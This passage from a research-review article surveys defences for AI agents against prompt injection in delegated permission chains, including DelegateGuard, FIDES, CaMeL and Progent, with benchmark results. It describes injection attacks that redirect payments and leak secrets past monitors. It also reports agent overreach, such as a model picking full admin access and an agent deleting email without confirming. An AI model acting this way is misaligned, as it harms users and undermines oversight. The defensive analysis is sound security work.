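Qwen proposed 102 unsafe actions in these conversations. Without the monitor, 38 of the 45 attacked runs leaked data (84.4%), compared with nine (20%) when the monitor was used. All 45 benign runs succeeded.

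All nine leaks came from code review, which had nine attacked runs, one for each combination of three arrangements and three places to plant instructions. So DelegateGuard prevented no leaks in code review, though it prevented every leak in the other four workflows. The remaining leak rate of 0.20 therefore depends on which workflows the researchers chose. If two of the five had worked like code review, the rate would probably have been 0.40.

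The code-review agent handled details of a security flaw that developers were keeping secret until they could fix it. Its job was to post a review comment, which outsiders could read. An attacker got it to include the secret details in the comment. The monitor allowed the comment because it came from the right agent, for the right purpose, with a permitted label and sink.

### Proposition 1

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a better implementation of the same rules couldn't have prevented this leak. Their Proposition 1 assumes that:

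- the monitor decides using only the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants;
- it ignores the content and length of the message;
- an active chain of grants authorizes a sink that outsiders can observe.

Under these assumptions, an agent can send secret content through that sink with the monitor's permission. The proof compares two messages:

1. Choose a chain that lets an agent post comments with a particular purpose and set of labels.
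2. The chain authorizes a harmless comment with those details, so the monitor permits it.
3. Replace the harmless text with the secret, and keep everything the monitor examines the same.
4. The monitor has the same information as before, so it makes the same decision. An outsider can then read the secret.

As stated, the proposition applies to "arbitrary secret content", which is slightly too strong. Step 3 requires the labels to stay the same. If trusted software had labelled a customer record correctly and the grant didn't include that label, substituting the record would change what the monitor examines, and the monitor could refuse. The proof covers any secret if the agent can misreport labels, but otherwise only secrets with a permitted label. The paper is inconsistent about whether agents can do this. In its design, the software that fetches data assigns labels that agents can't remove,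 but in some of its tests, agents declare their own labels and can leave them out.

The same reasoning explains what happened to Alice, since the payment server had no information that set the attacker's account apart from the supplier's.

DelegateGuard let through three of 26 attacks designed to stay mostly within the granted permissions. All three were in code review, and a simple list of permitted sinks let the same three through. DelegateGuard did better on ten other unauthorized actions that the list allowed. These were unauthorized because either someone had revoked the grant or the agent was sending the wrong kind of data to a permitted sink. A filter that looked for the secret in outgoing text stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

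These tests are small, and the people who designed the rules also wrote the benchmark. Most of the tasks come from templates, and the two models in the main test are far weaker than current ones. In a further check that included models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, the leaks again came only through code review. The team also ran the monitor on 517,401 real emails from the energy company Enron, but the monitor reads labels, not text, so this showed only that it works at scale.

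### Binding a grant to a purpose

A purpose could in principle rule out the 450-euro payment, since Alice never asked anyone to pay a stranger. But DelegateGuard's purposes are only names arranged in a hierarchy. When the researchers attacked the naming scheme, the limits on labels and sinks stopped them from gaining anything. The code-review leak happened under a valid purpose.

The purpose of a permission can also be lost before it reaches the server. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to one person, and the system records this correctly. But it then issues a credential that permits sending mail without specifying the recipient or content. The mail server correctly validates the credential, but can't check whether the message matches what the user approved.

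*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) proposes a more precise kind of purpose. In its system, IntentFlow, a model turns the user's request into an *intent contract*, a record of the action, recipients, files and other values that the user authorized. Ordinary code then compares each sensitive argument of a tool call with the contract. A hand-written directory translates phrases such as "my manager" into an address.

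Alice's request to "settle the supplier invoices" doesn't mention any accounts. For IntentFlow to help her, the company would have to supply a directory of suppliers' accounts, which would be the same as the list of approved payees. The contract helps most when a request is specific, such as "pay invoice 1042".

In a benchmark of 200 attacks, 101 succeeded when the defense checked only where arguments came from, and 24 succeeded against IntentFlow. IntentFlow blocked all 134 attacks on arguments that determine whom or what a call reaches. The 24 successful attacks changed text such as an email's subject or a file's contents, much like the leak in code review. IntentFlow also completed all 200 matching benign tasks and 46 of 50 harder ones.

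The researchers gave IntentFlow a correct contract for each task and told it which documents contained injections. A real system would have to work out both itself. On tools without declared argument types, their software missed 25.9 percent of the arguments that needed strict checks. In a separate test with web addresses that were hard to resolve, IntentFlow completed only 14 of 30 benign tasks. Asking the user about the unclear cases raised this to 28, assuming the user always answered correctly.

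### Keeping untrusted text away from the payee

The other addition is to record where each piece of information came from and prevent untrusted text from determining sensitive arguments. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' actions, places this approach in the older field of information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where the labelled data can go.

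Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft. It labels each value as trusted or untrusted, and anything that combines the two is untrusted. Applied to the attacker's invoice, it would work like this:

1. The company marks Alice's request as trusted and the invoices as untrusted.
2. When the agent opens an invoice, the software stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model planning the task never reads the note.
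3. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the account number from the invoice. The result stays untrusted because it came from the invoice.
4. The agent asks to pay that account. A policy requires the payee to be trusted, so the software refuses.

A policy can set a separate rule for each of a tool's arguments. Costa and colleagues give the example of a messaging tool whose recipient must come from a trusted context, while the message may include text from the web.

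A strict policy would refuse every payment, even to genuine suppliers, because their names also come from untrusted invoices. If the agent looks up one of these names in the company's supplier list, the result is untrusted too. FIDES can relax this by limiting the second model to a fixed set of answers, such as the names of 40 approved suppliers. The policy can then accept the answer because it carries little information. An attacker might still get the agent to pay the wrong approved supplier, but not anyone outside the list.

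Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer, since this limits the text's influence to one bit. Zhou and Zhang point out that one bit can determine the whole decision. For example, if the question is whether Alice has approved an invoice, an attacker only has to make the answer "yes".

FIDES also tracks who may read each piece of data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that combines them. FIDES allows a message to be sent only if everyone who can see the destination may read the data. With correct labels, this rule would have blocked the leak in DelegateGuard's code review. But it would also have blocked legitimate comments based on the secret material, unless someone with authority had cleared them for release.

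### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from reading more strictly. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. An interpreter runs the program, records where every value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call. Text in an invoice can't add a step to the program, because the model writes the program before the system reads the invoice.

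The text can still supply a value that the program uses. For example, a program might read the account number from each invoice and pay that account. The separation prevents the note from adding a payment, but without a CaMeL policy about payees, the program would send an existing payment to the attacker.

Writing the program in advance requires knowing what each tool will return. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the default tool descriptions in common benchmarks omit this information, so the researchers had to add it before CaMeL could complete a reasonable share of tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticises the use of a restricted form of Python for the programs, because features inherited from Python make it hard to verify in advance where data will flow. The paper recommends a language designed for the purpose.

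### What the protection costs

In tests on AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every injection with suitable policies. With policies enforced, it completed 8 percent more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. With the policies switched off, its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3 percent.

Other evaluations on AgentDojo found larger drawbacks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) compares published results for CaMeL with those for TACIT, a newer system in which agents write Scala programs. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks on. *SPA* (2026) tested a design that, like CaMeL, plans before reading any data.

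| System | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with o4-mini | 1 of 963 | 63 to 81%, depending on the type of task | *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* |
| TACIT with o4-mini | 1 of 963 | 48 to 69%, depending on the type of task | *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* |
| CaMeL, adapted code | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) | *SecureClaw* |
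| CaMeL with policy checks | Not comparable | 18 of 48 (38%) | *The LLMbda Calculus* |
| SPA | 0 of 949 | 29%, down from 53% without flow control | *SPA* |

The security results are far more consistent than the task results, which depend on the model, the policies and the software connecting them to the benchmark. CaMeL completed 74.3 percent of travel tasks with o4-mini but only 1.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A near-zero success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks is more convincing here than it would normally be, because the protection doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack.

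Many of the tasks that SPA blocks resemble paying an invoice. About 53 percent of its runs stopped at flow control, typically because the plan used untrusted output from one tool as a sensitive argument to another. A company whose invoices are its only record of what it owes will run into this constantly.

Both designs also use more computing power. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted them to agents that operate a graphical interface. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the tokens of an undefended agent, and the FIDES version added 29.6 times because it consulted the planning model again at every step. Altered pixels in a screenshot still got past the strongest additional checks, because a fixed plan can't guarantee that the agent sees what is really on the screen.

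### Recovering some of the lost tasks

Labels often spread further than they need to. If an agent reads 20 invoices and one is suspicious, a cautious system marks everything the agent writes afterwards as untrusted, including text based only on the other 19. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected a result and removes the other labels. Under a policy like that of FIDES, it let through none of 34 attack calls. But it kept the labels for almost all of the attacks rather than every one, so it gives up some certainty to complete more tasks.

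*APPA* (2026) addresses what happens after an agent reads untrusted data. In a simple system, the agent's permissions can only shrink from then on, until it can't finish its job. APPA lets the agent inspect untrusted data in an isolated branch so the main task can continue, and uses a policy to choose what to do next after a refusal.

The LLMbda system relies on *endorsement*, a rule that lets particular untrusted data influence a protected decision. It completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policy checks. Endorsement reduced security somewhat in one category of tasks, as expected, because every endorsement is an exception that an attacker might use. For Alice's company, endorsing a choice among approved suppliers seems reasonable, but endorsing any account number found on an invoice would remove the protection.

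### A wrong value from a trusted source

Tracking where a value came from can't show that it is the value the user wanted. Ameur and colleagues tested 50 cases in which the agent took the wrong value from trusted company material. In one, the user asked the agent to send a document to their manager, and the agent picked the legal team's address from the company directory.

A check on sources alone allowed all 50 wrong calls, while IntentFlow blocked them all and completed all 50 benign tasks. The researchers' simplified version of CaMeL's check also blocked all 50 wrong calls, but it rejected 16 benign tasks because it required the exact value to appear in the request. This comparison is weak evidence about the real CaMeL, but it shows that the source and the purpose need separate checks. If someone had tricked the accounts department into adding the attacker to the supplier list, the attacker's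 account would come from a trusted source and a source check would allow the payment.

### What the payment server would have to know

A delegation chain tells the payment server who signed each grant, which calls it permits and when it expires. The additional checks need information from elsewhere:

| Check | Information the server needs | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved payee | The suppliers' current accounts | The company's finance department |
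| Purpose | The values Alice authorized, or a rule for each purpose | The authorization server, in the root grant |
| Safe disclosure | Who can read the destination, and what the message reveals | The service that publishes the message |
| Source of arguments | Where each value came from, including text that earlier agents read | The software running every agent in the chain |

It is easy to send a server a payee list, or a purpose if the root grant includes one. Sending the source of an argument is much harder, because the delegation chain records the path of authority but not the path of content, which Surapani and colleagues show in a separate diagram. The payment server would need a signed report from the agent's software about where the content came from, and a reason to believe it. The language model must not be able to write the report or use its signing key, because the attacker's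 note could then influence the report too.

The history can also get lost when one agent delegates to another. FIDES assumes that the user's message is trusted. If the worker's software treats the orchestrating agent's instructions as a user's message, the attacker's account number arrives labelled as trusted, even though it came from an invoice. Multi-CaMeL, the system in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, avoids this by sending instructions and tool data between agents through separate channels. This works only if every agent in the chain uses compatible software.

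Alice's company could avoid some of this by treating grant signing as a sensitive call. The orchestrating agent's software would refuse to sign a grant whose payee came from an invoice, so the payment server wouldn't need a report about sources. This protects the company from its own agents, but a bank can't verify that every customer does it. For payments, the bank would do better to ask each company for a list of approved accounts and check each payee against it.

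## Protecting the first grant

If Alice's company puts its supplier list in the root grant, no later grant can add a payee. Niyikiza therefore calls the root grant the ceiling for the whole chain.

The payment server compares each later grant with its parent, but the root grant has no parent to compare it with. The server can confirm that a trusted key signed the root grant and that it hasn't expired, but not that its limits suit the job, so a root grant that allows any payee will pass.

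### Persuading the root issuer

Niyikiza's March draft lists "social engineering of the root issuer" among the threats that the format doesn't address. An attacker who convinces the issuer to sign a broad root grant gets broad permissions through normal issuance, and chain verification can't detect the attack. The June draft drops this entry but still warns about a malicious or compromised issuer that signs overly broad grants. A misled but honest issuer is a different problem, which the June procedure can't detect either.

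An attacker may be able to influence the root grant without misleading a person. In the March draft, an agent asks the authorization server for a root grant by listing the tools and limits it wants, and the server may grant less. The issuing steps cover the agent's key and identity but don't specify how the server decides what the user's task requires. The sample request uses an OAuth mode in which a program logs in as itself, with no user involved. If Alice's orchestrating agent read the invoices before making this request, the attacker's note could shape the root grant just as it shaped the worker's grant.

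The company should decide the limits of the root grant before any agent opens an invoice. If that isn't possible, it should get the limits from records and people that an invoice can't influence.

### Four ways to write a root grant

"Settle the invoices" gives no accounts, amounts or folders, so something has to supply them before the authorization server signs.

| Method | What an attacker must influence | What happens when the task needs something unforeseen |
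|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | The template's author, the choice of template, or a value that fills a blank | The request fails until someone edits the template |
| Organisational policy | The people or records behind the policy, such as the supplier list | The company refuses, or refers the case to someone who can make exceptions |
| Model that reads only trusted text | The user's request, or anything else the company wrongly treats as trusted | The model has to propose more permissions after the agent has read untrusted text |
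| Confirmation by the user | What the user sees or believes | The user can approve anything within her own rights |

In DelegateGuard, a program that Tran-Truong and colleagues call a "trusted adapter" fills in templates. In real use, they want the adapter to follow firm rules: unlabelled data can't leave the company, a new outside destination needs the user's confirmation or an organisational rule, and a signed log records every root grant. But if a model picks the template after reading the invoices, the attacker's note could still steer the model from a template for known suppliers to one for new suppliers.

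Organisational policy can supply many of the grant's details without consulting a model. In Biometric Update, Vivek Vuppala describes an employee who asks for access to a customer's dashboard. The system takes her identity from her login, finds the dashboard in a catalogue of those she is allowed to know about, and checks that she works on that customer's account. None of these steps depends on what the agent has read. But policy usually covers everything a person's job allows, so it might let Alice's agents pay all 40 approved suppliers when only three have sent invoices.

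A company can combine the methods. Ordinary code can start with a template, remove any permissions that policy forbids Alice to have, and keep only those that a model also proposes. The model can then only remove permissions from the template, and a person needs to decide only about additions.

### DelegateGuard's faulty root grants

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested what happens when the adapter makes a mistake. They kept DelegateGuard's monitor unchanged and reran their 45 attacks and 45 legitimate tasks under eleven configurations, one of which was correct.

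| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, narrow grant | 0 | 0 |
| One extra outside destination | 30 | 0 |
| One extra outside destination, and missing labels | 30 | 0 |
| Purpose too broad | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong label on the data, which the grant doesn't permit | 0 | 45 |
| No permission to transmit | 0 | 45 |
| Extra permitted labels | 0 | 0 |
| Missing labels | 0 | 0 |
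| Wrong label on the data, which the grant also permits | 0 | 0 |
| An extra operation | 0 | 0 |
| More delegations allowed | 0 | 0 |

The damaging mistake was adding a single web address, as someone might do for convenience. It let through every attack that sent data outside or gave another agent excessive permissions. Only the 15 attacks that acted after a revocation still failed. The payee wildcard in Alice's root grant is the equivalent mistake, since it also adds destinations that the task doesn't need.

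A purpose that was too broad blocked every legitimate task, even though a broader grant should permit more. The paper doesn't explain this, but it is probably because DelegateGuard recognises a narrower purpose only by a slash, as in `contract.summarize/format`. A grant for `contract` would therefore not cover `contract.summarize`, which has a dot. If so, the result comes from the naming scheme, and a purpose that really covered more tasks might not fail so safely.

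The five harmless mistakes were harmless only because none of the 45 attacks in this test exploited them. An extra label would matter in the code-review workflow, where the agent can post to a page that outsiders read. If that label let the agent handle customer records, it could post them there.

### Permissions written by a model

A model can tailor a grant to a task that has no template. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write the first policy from the user's request alone, before the agent calls any tools. The policy lists permitted tools and limits on their arguments, and ordinary code checks every call against it. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates. A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, then determines whether each update narrows or expands the policy. Narrowing takes effect automatically, while expansion needs approval.

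In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy permits only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to Slack. The model proposes tools for reading email and posting to Slack, which is an expansion, and someone approves it.
3. The agent looks up Alice's Slack name, and the model narrows the policy so that the agent can post only to her.
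4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this persuades the model to propose a tool for sending email, the solver flags an expansion and the approver can refuse.

Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, another benchmark. Only 6 percent of updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Persuasive text can't change the solver's answer.

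Shi and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate and malicious expansions reach the model through the same channel. The useful tools in step 2 and the harmful one in step 4 both came from an email. The solver detects an expansion but doesn't determine whether the user would want it, so Progent's protection depends on the approver. The approver can deny every expansion, ask a person or approve everything, but approving everything would let the stranger's request through.

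Automatic narrowing has a weakness too. Between steps 2 and 3, the policy lets the agent post to anyone on Slack. If the planted text had arrived then, it might have led the model to narrow the allowed recipients to the attacker alone. The solver would have accepted this, since the new policy would have permitted fewer calls than the old one. The attacker's 450-euro payment passed the subset check for the same reason.

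Conseca, a 2025 design by Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian, tries to keep untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy. According to Zhou and Zhang, it derives policies only from context that someone has designated as trusted. This blocks the attacker's note as long as the designation is right. If Alice pastes a supplier's email into her request, or the trusted context includes file names that outsiders can choose, an attacker's text can still reach the model. MiniScope, a newer system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, selects permissions to cover the plan an agent proposes. An agent that made its plan after reading the note would get permissions for the attacker's plan.

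A low attack success rate doesn't show how often a model's policy fits the task, and there is less evidence on that. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured a smaller step, in which Claude Sonnet 5 labelled tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting something. The model had only each tool's name, description and input format. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, it identified the main action correctly for 90 percent, but its full set of action labels matched the human labels for only 69 percent. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so ordinary ones may be easier. If the model misses a spending label, though, a rule about spending money won't apply to that tool. Yan didn't test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions.

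Models can also choose far broader permissions than a task needs, even without an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated reviewer stopped it. One case doesn't show how often this happens.

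### What the user confirms

If neither policy nor a template can settle whether to grant a permission, Alice has to decide. She should see the permissions that the authorization server will sign, described by ordinary code and not by the agent. The screen should also show her facts she can't check by eye, such as whether an account number is on the supplier list.

The user's approval must apply to exactly what she saw. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the approved version so that later checks enforce the same limits. They describe a system, SUDP, that ties the user's approval to a standardised description of one operation. A separate program holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches the description. In Vuppala's design, too, the service that grants access reads the approved details from the stored record and ignores the agent's account of them. The approval covers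 a single request and expires if unused.

Alice must also confirm through a channel that the agent can't operate. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting her email anyway. An approval button isn't enough either if the agent controls Alice's browser, because the agent could click it. For risky requests, Vuppala recommends something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login key stored on Alice's device) or a biometric check that a live person is present.

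A passkey shows that Alice was present, but not what was on her screen. If the agent can alter the page, it could show her a payment to a supplier while she approves one to the attacker. The authorization server should send the payment details to a page or device that the agent can't change, such as the company's app on Alice's phone.

A resource server can also require a fresh approval for a particular call. Niyikiza leaves this out of the basic procedure, but the June draft lists what an extension would have to specify: what data the approval signature must cover, how recent the approval must be, whose keys count and how many people must approve. The extension must also preserve the approval requirement when an agent delegates. Otherwise, the orchestrating agent could avoid asking Alice by giving the payment to a worker whose grant doesn't mention approval.

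### How well people judge requests

Frequent approval requests don't reliably stop dangerous commands. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so even careful users would approve most of them. A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for coding sessions and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

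Anthropic ran this study to justify replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer, which blocked 937 (89 percent) of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects, but the difference is still very large. Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but points out that the automated reviewer misses 11 percent.

Using both the reviewer and the testers doesn't help much. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, so the two together would have missed 110. If the testers had caught those commands at their overall rate, they would have refused about 16. The commands that a model misses may also be hard for a tired person to spot.

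People without a software background face a similar problem. Yan had 113 of them supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third group chose standing rules in advance. These rules set each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, to "allow", "ask" or "never".

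The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the model. Its members set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put off most of the decisions. They then approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

These figures imply that about 60 percent of the overreach went ahead under standing rules and about 40 percent when people approved each action. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why the rules did worse. People who approved each action still did far better than Anthropic's testers. The tasks aren't really comparable, but a plain description of an email is probably easier to judge than a shell command, and 18 prompts are less tiring than 50. The simulated agent in Yan's study overreached on its own.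 An attacker who could influence the wording of a request might get more approvals.

An attacker could also wear Alice down with a document that makes an agent request many harmless permissions before the harmful one. The company can limit this by capping the number of requests per task and refusing the rest.

Asking Alice once to approve the whole task is better than asking her to approve each action. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of its agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Some of those rejections must concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they suggest that people read plans. A root grant with definite limits also settles questions in advance, as "allow" and "never" settings do, whereas "ask" leaves them until the agent makes a request.

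### Whether narrow grants make agents useless

An agent often can't know what a job requires until it has started, so a narrow root grant may stop it halfway. In DelegateGuard's tests, simple scripted agents with narrow grants completed every legitimate task in all five workflows, and so did four language models in a separate check. But the researchers had designed both the tasks and the grants, so they knew exactly what each task needed. The results depended on that knowledge, since leaving out one operation in their tests of faulty grants blocked all 45 legitimate tasks.

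Progent is a better test because a model had to work out the permissions. Shi and colleagues report that agents remained about as useful as before and that 6 percent of updates needed approval. A long task could still interrupt its user fairly often. If each of ten updates independently had a 6 percent chance of needing approval, the chance of at least one request would be 46 percent. Systems such as CaMeL and SPA have much lower completion rates, but this is weak evidence for the objection because they also restrict how untrusted data can influence a call.

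A more serious worry is that people remove limits that frustrate them. A quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's coding agent start in a mode that skips the permission prompts. If Alice's root grant fails every week, someone will eventually add a wildcard, much like the convenient web address in DelegateGuard's experiment. The company therefore needs a quick, safe way to extend a grant.

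Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing limited exploration first and asking separately for anything more. For Alice, this could work as follows:

1. The authorization server signs a root grant that lets the orchestrating agent read the invoices and propose payments, but not make any.
2. The agent submits a list of invoices, amounts and accounts.
3. Ordinary code compares the accounts with the supplier list and checks that the company ordered what each invoice charges for.
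4. The server signs a second root grant for the payments that match, and refers the others to a person.

The agent writes its list after reading the attacker's note, but the list is only a proposal. The genuine suppliers are paid without a confirmation prompt, while the attacker's account is referred to someone who can investigate.

Zhou and Zhang also argue that the permissions a task needs depend on the plan. An agent that pays the account number printed on each invoice needs permission to pay anyone, while one that identifies the supplier and pays the account on file needs permission to pay only listed suppliers. Both plans settle ordinary invoices, so the narrower grant doesn't make the agent less useful here.

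When a supplier really has changed banks, a person still has to approve the new account. Alice's passkey can prove that she approved it, but the same false note could persuade her too. Before the finance department adds the account to the list, it should call the supplier on a number from its own records, not the one on the invoice.
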